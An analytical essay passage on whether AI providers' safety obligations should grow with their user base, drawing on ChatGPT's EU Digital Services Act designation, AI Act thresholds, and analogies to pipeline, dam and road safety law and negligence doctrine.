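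Nobody outside OpenAI could see this until the company published the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025. On October 22, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that an assessment had begun (Euronews, 2025). According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026. It missed that target. Brandstätter (2026) noted in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still deciding whether the law applied when OpenAI reported about 159 million users in late April.

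The European Commission designated ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, along with the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox. All three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

ChatGPT crossed the threshold in April 2025, and the duties start at the end of December 2026, a little over twenty months later. About six months passed before OpenAI published a figure above the threshold, the Commission took ten to decide, and the Act allows four for preparation. Over the same period, the average number of users more than quadrupled. The ordinary rules for search engines applied to ChatGPT throughout, but the requirements for an annual risk assessment and an outside audit did not.

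Some of that delay need not happen again. The Act lets regulators ask a fast-growing service for up-to-date figures at any time, and its preamble mentions exponential growth as a reason to do so. A request in the summer of 2025 would have shown that ChatGPT had passed the threshold. Most of the ten months of deliberation went on a legal question that the Commission has now answered. The remaining four months are fixed, and in mid-2025 ChatGPT search was growing fast enough to double its users in that time. Lawmakers who expect such growth could set the threshold well below the level that worries them, much as Anthropic's first safety policy set its warning level below the dangerous one.

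Enforcement takes even longer. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land. At a similar pace, any first fine over ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028. A provider can also withhold its assessment from the public until three months after it receives the audit report. If the first audit takes a full year, OpenAI could publish its assessment as late as March 2028.

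The likely size of a penalty gives OpenAI a reason to prepare anyway. The maximum is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The DSA's strictest tier covers only online platforms and search engines, so a large user count alone is not enough for designation. The dispute over ChatGPT was therefore about what kind of service it is.

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Act's definition of a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this well when it searches the web, since it takes a user's question, looks for pages and returns a paragraph with links. Lorente and Gardhouse add that the preamble of the AI Act already describes a chatbot that searches websites and merges the results into one answer as a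 way of providing a search engine. They reply to the complaint that publishers can keep their sites out of ChatGPT's results by noting that Google also indexes only a fraction of the web.

The case is weaker when ChatGPT answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse treat this as only a technical difference, since people ask the same questions for the same reasons and the model retrieves knowledge stored in its parameters. Their reading serves the law's purpose but departs somewhat from its wording, because the Act counts a search engine's users as people who see information that the service has "indexed", and a model's parameters are not an index in any ordinary sense.

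Others had doubted that the Act fitted generative AI at all. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2023 argument by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues that a chatbot is not a hosting service, the broader category that includes online platforms, because the model, not the user, supplies the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do supply their prompts. Some also publish custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions that other people can find and use. On this view, ChatGPT is partly a platform.

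The Commission took a middle course and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because one of the ways it can respond to users is by searching the web. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), concludes that classification depends on what a service does, not what its owner calls it, so the provider of any assistant with live web search and a large European audience should expect the same treatment. The Commission had already designated Google's and Microsoft's search engines, and in October 2025 it had indicated that AI models built into a designated service could fall under the Act.

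It remains unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The 159.1 million users OpenAI reported were users of the search feature, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say they are only part of ChatGPT's European users. They think most people use ChatGPT as a chat that may never search the web. OpenAI must assess its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think one could argue that this includes the chat function, but the Commission has not settled the point. The answer matters for risks that OpenAI must assess, such as those to mental well-being, because someone in distress who confides in ChatGPT late at night is probably not searching the web.

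Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because the system automatically determines when to search and runs a search on at least 46% of prompts. The Commission did not have to choose between this count and a narrower one, because the narrower one was already far above the threshold. For a smaller rival, the choice could decide whether the duties apply.

The dispute also shows a limit of the user-count view as the EU has adopted it. A companion app with 50 million European users would probably fall outside the strictest tier if it had no web search and did not let users publish content to one another, even if they became very attached to it. An assistant may come under the law by adding a search button, though this makes it no more dangerous.

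### Users and computing power in the AI Act

Reach also matters under the AI Act, but less. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and a model can enter that class in two ways.

The EU AI Act usually bases its stricter duties on a model's capability. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it. The European Commission's guidance estimated that training on this scale costs tens of millions of euros. Training computation is only a proxy for capability, but the developer knows the figure before anyone uses the model, and it does not change when users arrive.

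The other way is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, and reach counts in that decision. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the rule in the Act's preamble, says that a model may present systemic risk because of a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Its criteria include the number of business and end users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes a high impact from reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. It also lists the number of registered end users, but sets no threshold for them.

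This second route allows the Commission to impose duties on the developer of a cheaply trained model that becomes unexpectedly popular. Supporters of the user-count view can welcome that, although 10,000 businesses is a rough measure of exposure, because a dentist who drafts letters with the model and a bank that offers it to six million customers each count as one business user.

Under the DSA, the Commission looks at the people who use one service, such as ChatGPT's search feature, whereas under the AI Act it looks at the users of a model, including businesses that build their own products on it. A rule that counted only users of the developer's own app would miss traffic from other companies' software, which at OpenAI has grown faster than ChatGPT's user numbers.

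### Small services, cliffs and the meaning of a count

A small service can do more harm than a large one. An app that encourages 200,000 lonely teenagers to confide in an invented friend may do more harm than a homework assistant with 50 million users, but a rule based only on user numbers would give it no extra duties. Supporters answer that the user count was never meant to work alone. The DSA also requires online platforms that minors can use to protect their safety, even below 45 million users. This answer holds only where such other rules cover the service. A chatbot that shows nothing to the public may not be an online platform, so the app in this example could fall outside both the user threshold and the rule for minors.

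One remedy is to set lower thresholds for cheaper or more urgent duties. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, covers developers of publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must, among other things, offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, video or audio recording. A company that could not pay for a yearly audit of every systemic risk could still afford a duty like this.

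With a threshold, a small change in the number of users can also add or remove many duties at once. The DSA's extra duties can apply to a service with an average of 45 million European users, but not to one with 44.9 million. Roblox reported 46.6 million, according to PPC Land, and the Commission's list gives exactly 45 million for the pornography site XNXX. The Commission ended its designation of another adult site, Stripchat, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later, although the rule did not require Stripchat to show that it had become safer.

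A service must stay below the threshold for a full year before its duties end, so it cannot escape them through one quiet summer. A fixed number also lets companies know when to begin preparing, which a vaguer standard would not. But compliance is expensive for services just above the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designating ChatGPT, cites estimates as high as €260 million a year for one large platform. That would be almost €6 per user for a service with 45 million users, and €1.40 per user for ChatGPT search, with 185.6 million. *Searching for Answers* accepts that such costs could deter new competitors and so protect the largest existing companies. A duty that rose in several steps would reduce this problem.

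Companies also have an interest in reporting low figures, and the Commission publishes their counts without endorsing their methods. This is a somewhat reasonable concern for a service near the threshold. Under the Act, however, regulators can demand an explanation of the calculation, and a company that refuses to report can still be designated on other evidence. OpenAI published figures so far above the threshold that nobody needed to dispute them.

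The strongest objection is that the number of users does not measure harm. The DSA counts someone who looks up one recipe a month the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours every night. Messages or hours of use would track exposure more closely, and on ChatGPT they have grown faster than the number of users, but a regulator would find them harder to define and compare. Whether harm rises with use is a separate factual question.

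Supporters can reply that the 45 million threshold is only a reason to examine a service, and that the assessment that follows is supposed to measure how much harm it does. This is a fair answer, but it gives up part of the view's main practical advantage, which is that regulators can count ChatGPT's users without testing the model. They would have to test it to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for 185 million people. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has to turn broad worries about how AI influences people at scale into risks that someone can identify, measure and audit. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) adds that generative AI services change quickly and that providers have little guidance on assessing them.

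## The view that AI providers should upgrade like operators of shared infrastructure

Under the infrastructure view, when many people come to depend on a facility or live within its reach, its operator must make it safe enough for them, even if it was safe enough for the few people it affected when it opened. AI providers would likewise have to strengthen their safeguards at set points as exposure grows. This duty is modeled on older law. Gas pipeline operators in the United States have had such a duty since 1970, several states impose it on dam owners, and California's highest court applied a form of it to roads in 1972.

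### Why an operator might owe more when its facility has not changed

Suppose farmers build a small dam above empty pasture, and forty years later a town stands on the pasture. The dam hasn't changed and its owner has done nothing wrong, but a collapse that would once have flooded grass would now kill people. *The hazard classification of a dam can change over time (hazard creep)* explains that dam engineers divide risk into the likelihood of a failure and its consequences. The town has raised the consequences, so the owner can bring the risk back down only by making a collapse less likely. Likewise, once Spanner, the imaginary home-repair assistant, has many more users, its provider can bring the risk back down only by making failures less likely.

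The main reason to give this work to the owner is that nobody else can do it, though this may seem unfair to an owner who never asked for neighbors. A family in the town cannot inspect or strengthen the dam, and may not know that it lives in the path of the water. The operator may also profit from the growth. A pipeline company can sell more gas as houses go up along its line, although the farmers earn nothing from the town below their dam. The argument from profit is stronger for AI than for pipelines or dams, because an AI provider advertises for its users and can stop accepting new ones, while a dam owner cannot stop people from settling downstream.

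People come to rely on a facility, so closing it also does harm. A town needs gas in winter, and a business that has built its customer service on another company's model cannot replace that model overnight. If shutting down a service would hurt the people a safeguard is meant to protect, the provider has to make the service safer while it runs.

The infrastructure view resembles the view that duties should follow the number of users, but it bases duties on the number of people a service could harm. A pipeline can endanger neighbors who buy no gas, and an AI service can harm people who have never used it, such as those who receive a fraudulent message written with its help. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the older infrastructure laws also tend to set several levels of protection, each with a stated standard.

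### How the number of buildings limits a pipeline's pressure

American pipeline law has the most exact version of the duty. Operators of gas transmission lines, the large pipes that carry gas over long distances, must count the buildings near each stretch of pipe and limit the pressure accordingly.

*Pipeline Safety* (2026), a notice from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates American pipelines, traces the method's history from 1955, when the American Society of Mechanical Engineers added it to an industry standard. At first, an operator counted buildings only when it built the line. The 1968 edition of the standard made this a scaling duty by adding instructions for pipes whose surroundings had filled up since construction. Federal rules made a similar procedure binding in 1970 and applied it to pipes already in the ground, so operators of old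 lines had to check whether their pressure still suited the neighborhood.

An operator determines a pipe's class by counting the buildings intended for people within 220 yards of either side of the pipe along any continuous mile. Because the mile can start anywhere, the operator cannot lower the count by splitting a cluster of houses between two sections. A pipe also falls into Class 3 if it lies within 100 yards of a building or a small outdoor area, such as a playground, that 20 or more people normally use. This second test covers places where one failure could hurt many people even though few buildings stand nearby.

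The class determines a design factor, which enters the formula for the highest pressure the pipe's design allows. Code of Federal Regulations' *Pipe Design* gives the formula as

*P* = (2 × *S* × *t* / *D*) × *F* × *E* × *T*

*S* is the yield strength of the steel, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. *t* is the wall thickness, *D* is the outside diameter, and *F* is the design factor. *E* allows for weak seams and *T* for hot gas, and both equal 1 for a pipe with a sound modern seam and gas at ordinary temperatures.

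For a pipe 30 inches across with a wall 0.375 inches thick, made of steel with a yield strength of 52,000 pounds per square inch (psi), the part of the formula in brackets is 2 × 52,000 × 0.375 / 30, or 1,300 psi. The steel would reach its yield strength at that pressure. The design factor determines how far below 1,300 psi the operator has to stay.

| Class | Surroundings | Design factor | Design pressure of the example pipe |
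|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 buildings or fewer | 0.72 | 936 psi |
| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 0.60 | 780 psi |
| 3 | 46 buildings or more, or a gathering place close to the pipe | 0.50 | 650 psi |
| 4 | Mostly buildings of four or more stories | 0.40 | 520 psi |

If a developer builds 60 houses beside a pipe that used to pass ten farms, the design pressure falls from 936 to 650 psi. The steel then carries 50% of the stress it could bear before deforming, down from 72%. The rule requires a fixed extra margin at each step, and the operator never has to calculate how many deaths the margin prevents. Viewed as a scaling duty, the rule requires a lower chance of failure but does not require expected harm to stay constant.

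### What the operator can do when the class rises

When growth indicates a new class, the operator has to study the affected stretch of pipe. Under an earlier edition of the rules, Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the operator compares the pipe's design, construction and testing with what the new class requires. It also reviews the pipe's condition, operating and maintenance history, and actual pressure, and considers whether anything, such as a river, will stop the neighborhood from growing further.

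The operator then has 24 months from the change in class to bring the pressure into line. The deadline was one year in 1970, and regulators later extended it to 18 months and then to two years. For a pipe in satisfactory condition, Code of Federal Regulations' *Change in class location* and PHMSA's notice leave the operator several traditional choices. For the example pipe, moving from Class 1 to Class 3, they work out as follows:

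- The operator can lower the pressure to 650 psi, the limit for a new pipe in Class 3.
- It can rely on a pressure test, either a new one or an earlier one that lasted at least eight hours. In Class 3 the pipe may then run at two-thirds of the test pressure, provided that the stress stays within 60% of yield strength. A test at about 1,170 psi would allow 780 psi.
- It can replace the pipe. A wall 0.54 inches thick would allow the old 936 psi under the Class 3 factor.

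A successful test therefore lets an old pipe run at the pressure allowed for a new pipe one class lower, so an old pipe in Class 3 can run at the Class 2 pressure. If the area had grown only into Class 2, the same test at 1,170 psi would have let the example pipe keep its full 936 psi. Evidence that a particular pipe is strong can replace some of the margin, up to a limit.

Each choice has drawbacks, and some of them affect the public. Lowering the pressure reduces how much gas the pipe delivers, often to a growing district that needs more. The operator has to take the pipe out of service to test it again. Replacement is expensive, and the operator usually has to vent the gas inside the old pipe into the air. Industry associations told PHMSA in 2020 that operators spent $200 million to $300 million a year replacing less than 75 miles of pipe solely because of class changes. That is more than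 $2.5 million a mile, in many cases for pipe that the operators considered sound.

### The monitoring option that regulators added in 2026

Those complaints led to a new option, which took effect on March 16, 2026. An operator may now keep the old pressure in a Class 3 area if it monitors the pipe closely enough, an approach regulators call integrity management. It depends on inspection tools that travel inside the pipe and record corrosion, cracks and other defects.

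The option is open to pipe that has moved from Class 1 or 2 to Class 3, but not to pipe now in Class 4. An inspection tool must be able to pass through the pipe. The rule excludes uncoated pipe, pipe with wrinkled bends or certain weak seams, and any stretch that has leaked or ruptured because of cracks. It also excludes any stretch within five miles of similar pipe that failed because of cracks.

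The operator has two years to complete the first set of tasks:

- It inspects the pipe from the inside and repairs the serious defects.
- It tests the pipe to at least 1.25 times its maximum pressure, or relies on an earlier test to that level.
- It confirms from reliable records what the pipe is made of.
- It makes sure that valves on both sides of the stretch can limit the damage from a rupture.
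- It checks the coating, the protection against corrosion and the depth of soil over the pipe, and corrects what falls short.

After that, the operator patrols the route every month, searches for leaks four times a year and repeats the building count every year. It checks the corrosion protection along the line at least every seven years and continues to inspect the pipe from the inside. If the pipe leaks or ruptures in service, it has 24 months to go back to one of the older choices.

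Under the traditional choices, a test at 1,170 psi allowed the operator to run the example pipe at only 780 psi. With the inspections, valves and patrols added, the operator may run it at 936 psi after the same test, because the required test pressure is 1.25 times the operating pressure. Regulators have in effect accepted continuous monitoring as a substitute for 156 psi of margin.

PHMSA expects this to save $461 million a year, after subtracting $61.5 million in monitoring costs. It also expects the rule to prevent the loss of 1.3 billion cubic feet of gas a year. Its savings estimate is well above what the industry associations had said they spent on replacing pipe. The two figures may cover different things, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the larger one.

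The evidence that the option is safe comes largely from the special permits that preceded it. From 2004, operators could apply for a permit to use monitoring instead of the older choices. PHMSA has issued 46 of these permits, of which 36 are active, and no operator has reported a leak or rupture on pipe covered by one. Internal inspection also finds more problems than pressure testing. PHMSA cites a 2015 study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, in which inspection tools led to 663 repairs per 1,000 miles assessed and pressure tests led to 35.

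The NTSB warned PHMSA against drawing conclusions from the permits, which covered little pipe and were "rigorous by design". PHMSA had reviewed each application individually, invited public comment and turned down about half. The permits therefore covered good pipe, and a short stretch of good pipe might well go twenty years without a rupture under any rule. Some state regulators doubted that operators would manage the new option well because they had seen poor decisions in existing integrity programs. Accufacts, a pipeline consultancy, pointed to pipes that had ruptured soon after an inspection, but supported the proposal because of its strict extra conditions.

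The permit record is good evidence that monitoring works when a regulator decides which pipe qualifies. It is weaker evidence for the 2026 rule, which leaves that decision to the operator. Operators must notify PHMSA but do not need its advance approval, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *PHMSA Issues Final Rule Allowing Integrity Management Alternative for Class Location Changes* (2026). The final rule also admits pipe with some older types of welded seam that the 2020 proposal had excluded, and pipe for which PHMSA had refused a permit. How well the rule works depends a lot on how strictly inspectors check what operators report.

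For anyone who wants to copy the pipeline rules for AI, the new option also shows that a duty that grows with exposure can become cheaper to meet as inspection improves. This partly answers the complaint that such duties only get heavier. But operators have a strong incentive to press for the cheapest option, and after twenty years of permits they got it written into a general rule.

### Hazard creep below dams

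The usual danger to a dam is that water runs over the top and washes it away. Owners guard against this with a spillway, a channel that carries floodwater past the dam. How large a flood the spillway must handle depends on who lives downstream.

American regulators generally sort dams into three classes by what a failure would do. A low-hazard dam would probably kill nobody and cause little damage. A significant-hazard dam would probably kill nobody but could do serious economic or environmental damage. A high-hazard dam would probably kill someone. The class does not depend on the dam's condition, so even a well-kept dam can be high-hazard. Engineers call it "hazard creep" when people build below a dam and its class rises even though the dam has not changed.

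When a dam's hazard class rises, the law can require its spillway to handle a much larger flood. Spillways at low-hazard dams are commonly built for a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. At high-hazard dams, they generally have to pass the probable maximum flood, which is much larger and rarer. *Western Dam Engineering Newsletter, Volume 4, Issue 2* (2016), from the engineering company AECOM, illustrates the difference with a small irrigation dam, assuming that the 1-in-100 flood would send 1,000 cubic feet of water a second over the spillway and the probable maximum flood would send 10,000.

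The flow over a simple spillway is roughly *C* × *L* × *H*^1.5, where *L* is the crest's length in feet, *H* is the depth of the water above the crest and *C* is a coefficient that depends on the spillway's shape. With *C* at 3.0 and *H* at 5 feet, each foot of crest passes about 33.5 cubic feet a second. The crest must therefore be about 30 feet long to pass the 1-in-100 flood and nearly 300 feet long to pass the probable maximum flood. AECOM expects many owners to find such an enlargement too expensive, and they might have to store less water or give up the dam.

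Equalizer Dam in Colorado is one such case. An irrigation company owns the 20-foot dam, which dates from 1902. Until the late 1990s it stood above farmland and was classed as low-hazard. Builders then put up shops, offices and apartments below it, with one apartment complex at the foot of the embankment, and in 2009 the state reclassified the dam as high-hazard.

The spillway was 20 feet wide and could pass the 1-in-100 flood. Engineers had calculated in 2003 that it would need another 375 feet to meet the high-hazard standard, which would cost more than the owner could justify. They also studied covering the embankment with concrete so that it would survive water running over it, but that would have cost more than $2 million, and the water would still have reached the apartments. An earlier rehabilitation of the dam, with a new outlet gate, had cost $385,000, according to a Colorado project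 summary, *Equalizer Dam Rehabilitation*. The owner could have removed the dam, but neither the owner nor the community wanted to lose the lake, which had become the centerpiece of the new neighborhood.

By 2019, ten years after the reclassification, the company was still working on designs, such as dividing the reservoir into smaller ponds. Although the dam was in satisfactory condition, it did not meet the standard for its class. Everyone knew that the duty had risen, but the people below the dam were no safer. A pipeline operator, by contrast, has a firm 24-month deadline and can always comply by lowering the pressure. An irrigation company that has to store less water loses much of the benefit of its dam.

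Reclassification also depends on somebody noticing that people have moved in. The Massachusetts dam safety office requires owners to have an engineer review their dam's class at least every ten years, according to the Massachusetts Department of Conservation and Recreation's *Public Safety Notice Regarding Hazard Creep*. A town can grow a lot in that time. The notice adds that dam regulators generally have no control over what gets built downstream, so they often learn of new houses after people have moved in. An AI provider can see its growth much sooner and would have less excuse for waiting ten years between reviews.

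### Who pays when the neighbors arrive

Owners generally pay for the upgrades that hazard creep makes necessary, although public grants sometimes help. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Assignment of hazard potential* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, requires a dam's class to be reassessed after any change in downstream land use. A dam whose class changes must meet all the criteria for the new class. The owner, along with anyone else responsible for building and operating the dam, bears the risk of all future upgrade costs.

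An advantage of Iowa's rule is that the owner of a new dam can plan for it. The state also requires anyone proposing a dam to consider how people are likely to use the land below it, so a careful owner can choose a less populated valley or build a bigger spillway from the start. The rule is harder on the owner of an old dam, who could not have planned for a suburb. It also lets a builder put houses on cheap, dangerous land and leave the dam owner to pay for making it safe.

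Virginia divides the cost of dam upgrades between owners and builders. If a proposed development below a dam would raise the standard that the spillway has to meet, the builder can change the plan to avoid this. Otherwise, under the Code of Virginia's *Payment by developer or subdivider*, the builder pays for an engineering study and then half the cost of the upgrades that the project makes necessary. The builder does not pay for ordinary repairs, and the dam's owner keeps the legal liability for the upgrades. The rule applies only to dams with a map on file of the area that a failure would flood, so an owner who wants help with future costs has a good reason to draw the map early and keep it up to date.

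The disagreement between the two states matters for AI because the growth of an AI service does not always come from the provider's own customers. If a bank builds a service for six million people on a developer's model, the bank is somewhat like the builder below the dam. It has increased the harm that a failure of the model could do, and it profits from doing so. Iowa's approach would make the developer pay to make the model safe enough for those people, while Virginia's would require the bank to pay a share or change its plans. The developer would have less reason than a dam owner to complain about bearing the cost, since it sold the bank access and collects a fee for each use.

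### When traffic outgrows an approved road

The rule for roads, by contrast, comes from lawsuits. In California, a public body can be liable for an injury caused by a dangerous condition of its property, but state law gives it "design immunity" for a plan that officials approved in advance on reasonable grounds. The immunity keeps juries from second-guessing engineers. Because conditions on a road can change from those its designers had in mind, the immunity raised the question of how long an approval should last.

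In 1967 the California Supreme Court held that the immunity lasted indefinitely. One of that year's cases concerned an intersection designed in 1927, when some local traffic still moved by horse and buggy. Five years later, the court unanimously reversed its position. Its opinion, *Baldwin v. State of California* (Sullivan, 1972), describes a crash in Richmond. On August 28, 1967, Jesse Baldwin had stopped his truck in the fast lane of Hoffman Boulevard, waiting to turn left, when a car hit him from behind and pushed him into oncoming traffic.

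Engineers designed the boulevard in 1942 without a left-turn lane because few drivers turned there. By October 1963, after a new bridge and an industrial park had opened nearby, about 3,000 vehicles an hour passed through the intersection at peak times. The city's traffic engineer had reported 42 accidents and four deaths in less than four years. He estimated that proper signals might have prevented two-thirds of the collisions. The police, local businesses and the city council had all written to the state. A left-turn lane would have cost no more than $20,000.

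The court held that the legislature had not meant public bodies to ignore a design once it had gone "from blueprint to blacktop". Once the state has notice that changed physical conditions have made a design dangerous, it must act reasonably to correct the danger. The court answered the worry about second-guessing by pointing out that a jury in such a case considers traffic and accidents that the designers could not have known about, so it does not repeat their judgment.

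Sullivan took the idea from New York, where the state had "a continuing duty to review its plan" in light of experience. He contrasted Baldwin's case with a New York case about the timing of a traffic light in Buffalo. The city kept its immunity in that case because the lights had changed an estimated 1.5 million times over three years without an accident, and conditions at the intersection had stayed the same.

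The state objected that it would go bankrupt if it had to modernize every old road. The court replied that a separate rule already protected it, because a public body is not liable if its action or inaction was reasonable, given the probability and gravity of injury and the cost and practicality of preventing it. A cheap turning lane at a deadly intersection was an easy case under that rule, though rebuilding a mountain highway because traffic had grown by a tenth would probably be a hard one.

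In 1979, California's legislature accepted the main rule but let public bodies keep the immunity for a reasonable time while they find the money and do the work. If the work is impractical or they cannot afford it, they keep the immunity for as long as they reasonably try to warn the public. The bill's author explained that a recent limit on property taxes and rising insurance costs had left governments short of money.

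Brown (2001), in *Cornette v. Department of Transportation*, sets out the three parts of the amended rule. The injured person has to show that a change in physical conditions made the design dangerous, that the public body knew or should have known, and that it either had reasonable time to fix the problem or, lacking the means, did not reasonably try to warn people. The court also held that a jury should decide these questions when the facts are in dispute.

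The case concerned a freeway that the state had built in 1964 without a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Traffic and head-on crashes increased, and in August 1990 the state's transportation department, Caltrans, decided to install a barrier. Another car pushed the Cornettes across the open median in May 1992. Caltrans finished the barrier in January 1996. The Cornettes' evidence suggested that Caltrans had known of the danger by May 1989 and could at least have put up a temporary barrier before their crash. Caltrans replied that it had not known until August 1990 and that such projects usually took about five years. The trial judge had sided with Caltrans, but the supreme court agreed with the appeal court that the couple should have a new trial with a jury.

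If a court accepts five years as a normal time for a metal barrier, a duty to scale safeguards can lag far behind the danger. A "reasonable time" would have to be much shorter for a service that can grow as fast as ChatGPT has and whose provider can often change a filter in days.

The doctrine is also limited to cases where physical conditions change. The California Court of Appeal's *Alvarez v. State of California* (1999) confirmed that the 1979 amendment had not removed this requirement. A 2012 ruling concerned a lawsuit against the Golden Gate Bridge's operator over the lack of a movable median barrier. According to Midpage's *Dammann v. Golden Gate Bridge*, a summary by a legal research service, the court held that advances in safety technology were not changed physical conditions. An operator can therefore lose its immunity because traffic has grown, but not because a better barrier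 has been invented.

People often expect an AI provider to upgrade its safeguards when researchers find a better way to block harmful requests. A rule modeled on California's rule for roads would not require the provider to adopt the new method unless use had also grown or changed. It is unclear whether a more capable model would count as a change in conditions, since the closest comparison would be a road authority that rebuilt the road.

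When a public body loses immunity, it loses only a defense, and the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case to hold it liable. But in 2023 the supreme court held in *Tansavatdi v. City of Rancho Palos Verdes* that a city with immunity for a road's design may still have to warn people about a danger the design creates. A warning is usually the cheapest safeguard, so the law is slower to excuse a failure to give one.

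### What the three duties have in common

The pipeline, dam and road rules developed separately, but they have the same four parts: a trigger that depends on exposure, a reassessment that follows the trigger, a choice of responses, and a party who pays. Nuclear and bank regulation have similar parts.

| | Gas pipelines | Dams | California roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The count of buildings and gathering places near the pipe reaches a new class | New development downstream puts the dam in a higher hazard class | Changed physical conditions make an approved design dangerous, and the public body has notice |
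| Reassessment | A study of the affected stretch | A review of the dam's class, after any change in land use in Iowa and at least every ten years in Massachusetts | A continuing review of how the design works in practice |
| Responses | Lower the pressure, test, replace the pipe or monitor it | Enlarge the spillway, protect the embankment, store less water or remove the dam | Fix the road within a reasonable time, or warn if a fix is impractical or unaffordable |
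| Who pays | The operator | The owner, or in Virginia the owner and the builder | The public body |

Some triggers can be measured more precisely than others. A pipeline operator can count buildings to see whether there are 46. A dam engineer has to model a flood and judge whether it would probably kill someone. With roads, the trigger may be disputed until a jury decides, years after the accident. Supporters of the infrastructure view usually prefer the pipeline model because a duty starts protecting people sooner when its trigger is easier to measure precisely.

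That model might set Spanner's levels by the number of answers it gives a week, with a separate trigger for risky uses such as advice about gas boilers, much as a playground can put a pipe in a sparsely populated area in Class 3. When Spanner reached a new level, its provider would have a fixed time to examine the service and choose a response. It could cap sign-ups or withdraw the riskiest function, the equivalent of lowering the pressure. It could also pass a harder test, replace its filter or model, or keep the existing ones under much closer monitoring. If the monitoring missed a serious failure, the provider would lose that last option. Any business that built a product on Spanner and brought in millions of users might pay part of the cost.

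These duties are easier for operators to accept than a list of compulsory upgrades, because operators can choose their response and usually know which one is cheapest for their own facility. The pipeline rules do not, however, let operators decide how much safety is enough. An operator may lower the pressure or replace the pipe, but in Class 3 the design factor for new pipe is 0.50 either way, and an operator that wants to run old pipe above that level must justify doing so with tests and inspections. Nobody has yet worked out an equivalent number for AI services.

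## The view that ordinary liability law already requires it

In Baldwin's case, the California Supreme Court could rely on an existing standard to decide how safe a road should be, because state law already required public bodies to act reasonably. Private companies face much the same standard under negligence law, the part of tort law (the law of wrongs for which a victim can sue) that deals with carelessness. According to the liability view, negligence law already gives AI providers a scaling duty. Care has to match the foreseeable risk, so a provider has to take more care when its service reaches more people or its model becomes more dangerous, and no legislature needs to choose a trigger.

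People with very different politics hold versions of this view. Townhall's *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026) describes a proposal by Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), research director at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. He would rather make AI companies pay for the harm they do than set up an expert body to approve their models. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, rejects AI executives' talk of a legal vacuum because product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already bind their companies. But she also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Someone can therefore agree with Glock that the duty exists but doubt that lawsuits are enough to enforce it.

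### When a precaution becomes due

To win a negligence suit in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. How much care a company owes matters mainly for deciding whether it breached its duty.

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbor and sank, with nobody on board to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of the precaution. The owner was careless if

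*B* < *P* × *L*

The law requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Judges seldom give juries this formula and usually ask them instead what a reasonably careful person would have done, and a jury may weigh things that have no price. But the formula shows most clearly why the duty would grow with an AI system's use and capability.

An AI service might expose each user to a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an injury that a court would value at $5 million. If a safeguard costing $50 million a year halved that chance, it would prevent 25 cents of expected harm per user each year.

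| Users | Expected injuries a year without the safeguard | Harm the safeguard prevents each year | Is it worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | $2.5 million | No |
| 200 million | 20 | $50 million | Just breaks even |
| 1.2 billion | 120 | $300 million | Yes |

In this invented example, the provider could reasonably omit the safeguard at 10 million users but would be careless to omit it at 1.2 billion. If the same figures applied to ChatGPT, the duty to add the safeguard would have arisen when it passed 200 million weekly users, some time in the year after November 2023.

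Greater capability affects the same calculation. If a new model made the injury twenty times as likely, the safeguard would be worth its cost at 10 million users. Because the formula multiplies the likelihood of injury by the number of users, a rule based on capability alone or user numbers alone would leave out one factor.

Growth also changes what a provider can foresee. With 10 million users, the injury happens about once a year and could look like a freak accident. With 1.2 billion, it happens about 120 times a year, and a provider that reads its complaints should notice the pattern.

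The duty does not grow for every safeguard, though. The $50 million in the example is a fixed cost, like the cost of better training, but a filter's cost rises with use. A filter that costs 30 cents per user per year and prevents 25 cents of harm is not worth its cost at either 10 million users or 1.2 billion. Growth in users alone is therefore a stronger reason to make improvements that a provider pays for once than ones it pays for on every request.

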